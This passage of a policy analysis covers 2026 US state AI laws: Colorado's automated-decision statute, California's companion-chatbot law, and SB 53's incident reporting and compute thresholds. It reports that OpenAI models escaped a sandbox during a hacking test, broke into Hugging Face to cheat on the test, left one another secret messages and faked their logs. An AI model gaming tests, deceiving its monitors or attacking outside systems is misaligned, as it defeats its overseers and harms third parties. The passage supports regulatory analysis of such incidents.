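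Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's suit could still delay it. In July the Trump administration published a proposal against state AI laws. The proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

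The new law covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Its list of areas is much the same as the old law's, without legal services, but its duties are far lighter. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that companies no longer have an active duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that they no longer have to write impact assessments.

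From January, the finance company in the example can give its advance notice with a prominent link on its website. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must explain what part the score played. The applicant can then ask which product and version the lender used and where the data came from, correct factual errors, and have a trained person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". These rights will help someone whose file contains a stranger's unpaid debt, but they will do little about the model that marks down recent movers, because each applicant's data is correct and there is no right to correct the score itself. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law makes clear that developers can be held partly responsible, but someone has to find the pattern first.

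### Disputes over "influence"

The attorney general has to write rules for the new law by 1 January 2027, and his October draft shows how hard it is to define a use. Under the draft, officials would presume that a score had materially influenced a decision if the score concerned the applicant, the person deciding had seen it, and the decision was consistent with it. The company could rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that its employee had independently reviewed substantial information.

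Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A little arithmetic supports the point. If a model and a loan officer each make the right yes-or-no decision 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent

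of cases, even if the officer ignores the score. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of influence. But without some presumption the attorney general would have to prove what went on in the officer's head, and only the lender has the records. A presumption that the lender can rebut is a reasonable answer, provided that ordinary case notes are enough to rebut it.

The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A lawyer from the privacy group EPIC testified at the hearing on 26 October, and EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules in written comments. Business groups complained of conflicts with existing laws (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

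Two states can define the same use differently. California's privacy regulator has its own rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human judgement. A hiring tool that ranks candidates for a manager who then reads every CV may therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's. California also exempts businesses below certain limits, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. Colorado's new law has no minimum size and covers charities too, so a letting agency with five employees has to give the same notices as a national landlord.

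Colorado budgeted $46,190 for its law department to implement these requirements in the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is about 16 hours a week in total for all the covered employers, lenders, landlords and insurers in the state. By comparison, a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would mean supervising a small number of large companies.

### California's law on companion chatbots

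Companion chatbots were available for years before anyone regulated them. Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, appeared in 2017, and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. People had known since the 1960s that users can become attached to such programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

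On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, also called Eliza, on an app named Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Suicide usually has several causes, and it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed, but the suit brought the danger to the attention of American legislators. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243 three months later.

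| Date | Event | Days since the first reported death |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023 | La Libre reports the Belgian death | 0 |
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | 337 |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | 574 |
| 30 January 2025 | Padilla introduces SB 243 | 674 |
| 13 October 2025 | Newsom signs it | 930 |
| 1 January 2026 | First duties take effect | 1,010 |

The delay from the first reported death to the first binding duty in California was therefore 1,010 days, or about two years and nine months. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect slightly sooner, on 5 November 2025, after 953 days. The first reported death was in Belgium, so it arguably gave Californian legislators little warning. Counted from Garcia's suit, California's delay was 436 days.

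Two thirds of the 1,010 days passed before anyone introduced SB 243. The legislature took 256 days, and companies had 80 days to prepare. Colorado's first AI duties are due to take effect 959 days after Polis signed the original Act. Naming the uses in advance did not make Colorado faster, because businesses had years to fight heavy duties that affected a great many of them. SB 243 had a narrower target and lighter duties, and few politicians wanted to defend chatbots that talk to children about suicide. The EU's postponement of its list of high-risk uses also suggests that heavy duties take effect slowly even when lawmakers name the uses early.

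SB 243 covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and video-game characters that stick to the game. An operator has these main duties:

- If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, tell users that it is not one.
- Maintain and publish a protocol to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to a crisis service.
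- For users it knows are minors, give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

People harmed by a violation of California's companion chatbot law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Colorado's law on automated decisions can be enforced only by the state attorney general.

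These duties are modest. The rules for minors apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 may get no reminders. Legislators also removed from the bill a ban on unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive use. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it would amount to a complete ban for minors.

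SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT, because its definition of a companion chatbot depends partly on what a chatbot can do and not only on what its maker intended. A law limited to products sold as companions would not have applied to ChatGPT in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit, he started using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about suicide.

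Colorado's 2024 list did not cover this harm. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado had died in November 2023, six months before Polis signed the Act, after confiding in a Character.AI chatbot, but the case became public only when her family sued in September 2025. The Act would have required the company to tell users that they were talking to an AI system, unless that was obvious, but it required nothing about self-harm. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes the second law the state needed, the Chatbot Safety Act of 2026, which starts in January 2027. The new law goes further than SB 243 by requiring operators to estimate users' ages and to protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence.

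### Lawsuits that needed no AI law

Courts and companies acted before most of these duties applied. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's suit to proceed under ordinary product-liability and negligence law. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August, and OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. In November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a stronger measure than anything in SB 243. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

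State governments then used laws much older than chatbots. Nearly every state forbids unfair or deceptive business practices without naming specific products. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

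General laws of this kind do not need to list uses, because a false promise about a chatbot is deceptive whatever people use the chatbot for. They work less well against a company that promised nothing, and like negligence law, they are usually enforced after the harm. The state suits of 2026 came three years after the Belgian report. Those suits may lead to penalties and better safeguards, but SB 243 sets clear requirements for a new company before its first user signs up.

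### What a compute threshold would have caught

A compute threshold would have been useless for most of the decisions on Colorado's list. A credit-scoring model can be very small. Suppose one weighs 50 facts about each applicant, and its developer runs through a million past loans 100 times. By the usual formula, training takes about

6 × 50 × 100 million = 3 × 10^10 FLOP,

which a laptop can do in a few seconds. The European threshold of 10^25 is more than 300 trillion times higher. Companies that sell hiring and lending software rarely publish the size of their models, and some now build on large language models. But even where the underlying model exceeds a threshold, tests for help with biological weapons will not reveal that a lender's software marks down people who have moved house.

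Less is known about companion chatbots than their importance would justify. Press reports say that Chai based its Eliza chatbot on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that learned from about 402 billion tokens. That gives

6 × 6 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about one 700th of the European threshold. Chai trained the model further and has not published how much compute that took, but it is very unlikely to have closed the gap. Character.AI has not disclosed the training compute of the models that Setzer used, so nobody outside the company can say on which side of 10^25 they fell.

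The Raine family's suit concerns a much larger model, GPT-4o, which by the estimate Kumar and Manning use was above the European threshold but below SB 1047's. The EU's duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, four months after Adam Raine died. If they had applied earlier, OpenAI would have had to assess systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, but it is doubtful that this would have led to a test of how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager over hundreds of messages. SB 1047 would not have helped even with a lower threshold, because the critical harms it covered were mass casualties and very large losses.

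A legislature could lower the threshold to 10^22 FLOP and add a duty to test for harm to vulnerable users. The rule would cover many models that nobody uses as companions, such as translation systems and coding assistants, but a developer could still build a persuasive companion with a smaller model. Most of the rule's benefit would also come from its use-based part, because the duty names the harm to test for.

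### Whether the delay is acceptable

Use-based rules fit both harms better than compute thresholds do. A company cannot escape either state's law by switching to a more efficient model, and legislators do not have to revise the laws each time training methods improve.

Legislatures have to revise use-based laws when uses change. Colorado's attorney general can clarify what "materially influence" means but cannot add to the areas the law covers, so regulating automated decisions about who may join a dating service would require new legislation. California's SB 243 has a broader definition, but it would not cover a chatbot that harms people without forming a relationship with them, for example by giving bad medical advice in a single conversation.

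How much this matters depends on the harm done before legislators act. A borrower wrongly denied a loan can sometimes get one later, or compensation, but the families of people who died before 2026 cannot recover what they lost. The harm came one case at a time, so reports of early deaths could have led to faster action. A legislature could shorten the delay by requiring companies to report serious incidents involving any chatbot. Officials would then have learned of cases like the one in Colorado without a lawsuit. SB 243 comes close to this by requiring operators to report yearly to the state on how often they refer users to crisis services. The first reports are due from July 2027, more than four years after the Belgian case became public.

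## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the reporting requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as the state's companion chatbot law. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

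### Who comes under the law

SB 53's main trigger is compute. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions, explains that this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. If the developer then trains the model for another 2 × 10^25 operations and releases an improved version, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and that version is a frontier model.

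A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists this figure, raised from $100 million, among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

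A company's revenue is a reasonable guide to what it can afford but a poor measure of its model's capabilities. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and hardly any customers could train a model with three times the threshold amount of compute and still have only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested a trigger based on research spending, which would cover this start-up.

### What the law requires

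Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report with each new frontier model, stating its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
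- leave safety staff free to report serious dangers to the authorities.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days;
- summarise its risk assessments, and the part outsiders played in them, in the report on each new model;
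- send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The committee called this a "very light-touch approach". The law requires a company to explain how it manages catastrophic risks and then to do what it said, but sets no standard that a model has to meet before release. Because the company is bound by its own framework, a cautious company lawyer has a reason to keep it vague. The attorney general can seek penalties, but legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large". They also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

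The report on a new model does not have to state its training compute, so if a company publishes no report, outsiders cannot easily tell whether its model is below the threshold or the company is breaking the law. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

### New York and Illinois

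Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closer to SB 53.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Yearly revenue for the heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
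| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

New York's shorter deadline is an improvement, but only for incidents that its law covers. Illinois has a similar law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe both laws as inspired by SB 53, so a fault in California's definitions could easily spread to other states.

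### How California can update the definitions

By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft of the bill, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power by September.

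There is a good argument for leaving the choice to elected legislators, since it determines which companies the state regulates, but legislating will take time. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures, which requires a two-thirds vote. If the department recommends a new threshold at the end of 2026 and legislators agree in 2027, the change would normally apply from January 2028, two years after the law took effect.

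According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training or releases a model, and that outsiders can check. These criteria make the department more likely to recommend a definition based on compute than one based on tests of dangerous capabilities. The department must also consider recent evidence and the scientific literature, so it could still recommend a capability-based trigger, but it would have to explain why the result was worth the loss of early certainty.

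The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems.

### The break-in and the state's response

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

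At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Some people have since attributed this to the harms that SB 53 counts, others to its treatment of evaluations, and others to the compute threshold. Each explanation would call for a different amendment.

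### Harms that do not count

Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) summarises the four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares them with the break-in.

| Kind of incident | Further condition | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
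| A catastrophic risk materialises | Resulting harm; the risk itself must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | A cyberattack without human supervision, but no reported harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Not in an evaluation designed to elicit this; materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

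The law's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Legislators had therefore anticipated the kind of event that occurred at Hugging Face, but they did not require a report if it was small. They made this decision late, since the committee's September 2025 analysis lists it among the concessions to opponents, under which certain kinds of incident would count only if they caused harm.

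A rule that covers only actual harm keeps an emergency office from spending time on trivial events. But it is a poor way to learn about rare disasters, because most of the available evidence comes from near misses. Airlines have to report many incidents in which nobody is hurt, since a near collision reveals much the same fault as a collision. An equivalent rule for AI could require a report whenever a model gains access to outside computers without permission, even if it causes no damage. This would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, provided the models were above the compute threshold.

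### The exemption for evaluations

SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its fourth category, deception of the developer. If a model had injured someone during an evaluation because its developer had lost control of it, the third category would still have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also offers the explanation that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, but both descriptions are too broad.

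The exclusion also probably did not cover this test. It exempts an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. Researchers sometimes run such tests, for instance by giving a model a chance to disable its monitoring and checking whether it does. Reporting every time it does would be pointless, since the test is meant to elicit that behavior. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well its models could hack, not to elicit deception. According to Mission Local, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

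A lawyer could therefore argue that the fourth category applied. This would depend on whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law does not explain how to judge that. A group of models that hides its activity and attacks a real company seems a plausible example. A state official could reply that the models were seeking test information and did limited damage. Less was known about the deception when Snow gave the state's view, because the investigators did not publish their findings until late August.

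Legislators could fix this without changing any number by limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The exemption would then end when a model reaches somebody else's computer.

### The compute threshold

The models may also have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under SB 53. In that case the law would not have required a report even if people had died, because a critical safety incident has to involve a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

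The evidence is mixed on whether the models used in the break-in exceeded the law's threshold. Soon after Newsom signed the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations makes it more plausible that some of OpenAI's did too. But the break-in involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as more capable, so one may have exceeded the threshold while the other did not.

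In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment pointed to algorithmic progress and to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were below the threshold. In American government tests, these models were far more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow malicious instructions, and jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

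However, no report would have been due for this incident even if California had set the compute threshold at 10^25, because the first three categories would not have applied without an injury or enormous damage. A better list of harms would still not cover a dangerous model below the threshold. Legislators who want to be sure of hearing about the next such incident would have to change both the threshold and the list.

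Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable in Europe, though future incidents may not be. The European threshold is ten times lower than California's, which makes it more likely that the models were covered. But the European law also defines a reportable incident differently, so comparing the two laws does not clearly show where the threshold should be.

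### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident through "multiple state pathways". He has a good case as far as the list of harms goes. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

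His argument is weaker if the models were small. SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, but by Heim and Koessler's figures, its $100 million cost condition would have raised the effective threshold to about 2.7 × 10^26 operations by 2026. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would probably be a frontier model under SB 53 but would have been exempt from SB 1047. Nobody can say whether the vetoed bill would have applied without knowing how much compute was used to train the models.

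SB 1047's supporters can make a better argument about audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state begin mandatory audits. OpenAI voluntarily invited METR and Redwood in, but let them examine only activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A legally required auditor would probably have had more freedom, provided the law specified what the auditor could see.

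A reporting duty would have made less difference to what the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in, since Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility within days. It could have mattered more for an incident in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of that incident only in early September, when Reuters reported it. A confidential report within 15 days would at least have alerted the state before the attack on Hugging Face.

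### The case for a narrow law

California's Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53's limits, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is sensible, because an emergency office would learn little from thousands of reports about phishing emails written with a chatbot. But a law could exclude those emails and still require reports when models attack outside companies on their own.

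Newsom's spokesperson added that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the three definitions of who and what the law regulates. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and that definition is the main reason OpenAI had nothing to report. Legislators can amend it at any time, but nothing in the review prompts them to.

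### OpenAI's request and the attorney general's suit

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. It wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious events, such as breaking into computers or accessing confidential information, and to meet stricter security requirements throughout development. These changes would address what went wrong in July much more directly than a new compute figure, because they specify the behaviour to watch for and apply before release.

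OpenAI also stood to gain from its request. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Fortune that the cost of such monitoring could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for it, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had itself told Newsom a year earlier that start-ups often could not absorb compliance costs that large firms could. If legislators attached the new duty only to large frontier developers, a company with $20 million in revenue would be exempt. Kimura's objection becomes serious if they later extend the duty to smaller firms, as he fears.

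California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Such an allegation does not depend on how many operations OpenAI used or whether anybody was injured, but like the suits over chatbots, it comes after the harm.

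Criminal law fits even less well. Some opponents of SB 1047 relied on existing laws against hacking, but they had human hackers in mind. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably count as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking statute. But the Act generally requires that someone intended to get into the computer, and no person at OpenAI is known to have intended the models to enter Hugging Face.

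### Gathering evidence first

Ziosi and colleagues defend the reasoning behind SB 53 but accept that it needs strengthening. They describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, except that a bad policy, rather than the technology, may become entrenched. By making companies disclose what they know, SB 53 should give legislators better evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and the state checks their claims.

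This is a good reason to begin with light duties. It is also a reason to give those duties a wide trigger, because an unnecessary incident report is a small burden, while a missing one can leave the state unaware of a new danger. SB 53 instead gave one of its lightest duties a very narrow trigger. In its first year, a law meant to produce evidence about AI risks did not require a report on one of the clearest examples of a model escaping control. Legislators got that evidence from Hugging Face, OpenAI and journalists instead.

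The Carnegie report recognises the problem and concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must build up its capacity to evaluate models. It also calls for a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and helps produce ever stronger successors.

### California's review of November 2026

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws on 18 September, two years after vetoing tougher ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that worked together to defeat security measures. Moses reports that the order asked for recommendations on compulsory outside verification, auditors based inside companies, shutdown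 mechanisms and wider incident reporting.

Newsom had just signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited, so without further legislation a company can decide whether anyone checks its work and how much they see.

The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, who between them have worked in technology companies, universities and the White House. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, sets out its main proposals:

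- The state should write baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent assessors should test models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified ways to contain and shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- The state should be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

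Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has cited the review as criticizing reliance on the compute threshold. The proposal for baseline standards best addresses this criticism, because a standard for all companies would cover a dangerous model however little compute it took. Wider reporting and testing during development would address the other reasons SB 53 did not apply to the break-in.

The word "all" will be hard to apply, however. A two-person company that adapts an open model to write restaurant menus cannot pay for independent tests at every stage, and nobody would be safer if it did. The release also mentions independent oversight of "powerful" models. Legislators will therefore have to either make the baseline very light or find a new way to decide which models need the expensive tests. If they reject compute as the criterion, they will need another one that a company can apply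 before training is complete.

The proposed cap on self-improvement has a different kind of trigger, which is what a company does with AI in its own laboratories. The release describes the danger as a model that designs its own successor "without human input". If that became the legal definition, a company might avoid the cap by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of the work. A usable rule would need a measure of how much of the research people still direct and check.

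Safety groups welcomed the proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, which works on outside audits, urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use existing powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on legislation and said companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

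As of early December 2026, these are proposals, and SB 53's definitions have not changed. Moses expects the federal Justice Department, which has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's, to resist any binding safety standard. Until legislators act, a developer whose model breaks into another company without injuring anyone may have no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in to the state.

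## Frontier models below the threshold: the 2026 disclosures and the proposed replacements

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the models that broke into Hugging Face exceeded California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A model can be among the best in the world and still fall below that threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

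### What Anthropic did and did not disclose

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified on X that the low figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. The thread also quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under California's SB 53, so the law does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases the model or to report an incident that involves it. The law probably still covers Anthropic as a company, because one training run above the threshold is enough to qualify. The European threshold is ten times lower, and most of these models probably exceed it.

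Anthropic gave no total for any individual model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, points out that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10^26. Nesov's calculations use a guess of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. The disclosure therefore does not establish that the best model of 2026 was below the threshold.

Anthropic did not explain its counting method either. Chips can work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and 8-bit operations are much faster. California counts each as one operation, whereas the old American export formula gave more weight to longer numbers. A company may train a small model on text generated by a larger one. The European guidelines generally count the computation used to generate that text unless the text is public, but Anthropic may not. If a company keeps training one base model and releases several versions,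 as Nesov suspects both Anthropic and OpenAI do, the total for each version depends on whether the count restarts with each release. A legislator choosing a new threshold would need these details, because "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 10^25.

### The loss curves and the predictability premise

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who on 22 November had published the company's pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain, of the research group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data with a colleague. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. In return, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their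 heights, because each company measures loss on its own code.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because steady growth in compute lowers the loss by a smaller amount each year. With the classic exponent of 0.05, fivefold growth in compute and a starting loss of 0.9, the drop in one year is

0.9 × (1 − 5^−0.05) ≈ 0.07.

OpenAI's models improved at about a third of that rate until early 2026 and at more than twice that rate afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the exponent comes from web text and OpenAI has not published how much compute each model took, but it suggests that something besides compute changed. The most likely cause is better training methods. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

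Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, is concerned that part of the bend in OpenAI's curve could come from how the company measured it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI switched to a larger token vocabulary with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. This could hide real progress between 2023 and 2024, making the curve look too flat in those years, but it would not explain the steep drop two years later. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small.

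These disclosures weaken the premise that lawmakers can forecast the inputs. If the compute used in the largest training run grew four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 onward, it would reach 2 to 9 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Most of Anthropic's models that year used at most a twentieth of that compute. This does not refute the forecast, which covers only the largest run. But the trend rests partly on outside estimates for models whose developers publish no figures, and those estimates were too high for Claude.

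Developers are better placed than legislators to forecast. OpenAI knew its own methods when it predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, and any company can do the same for its next model if its methods stay the same. A legislator who extended the 2022–2025 trend to 2026 would have been off by a factor of seven. The argument from predictability is therefore harder to defend for a rule written years ahead, but it still holds for one that applies before release.

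The trends in different measures of progress also changed at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. Yet Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A regulator who tracked only loss would have missed the effect of reasoning models, and one who tracked only compute could also have missed the break in 2026.

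### How the same capability comes to need less compute

Developers have found many ways to get more from the same computation, such as choosing better training text, changing the design of the model or balancing its size against its data. Ho and colleagues put the combined gain at about sixfold a year. The earlier study *Algorithmic progress in language models* implied nearly threefold. If a certain capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the gain is g-fold a year, then after t years it takes

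10^26 / g^t.

| Years from now | FLOP needed at threefold a year | FLOP needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
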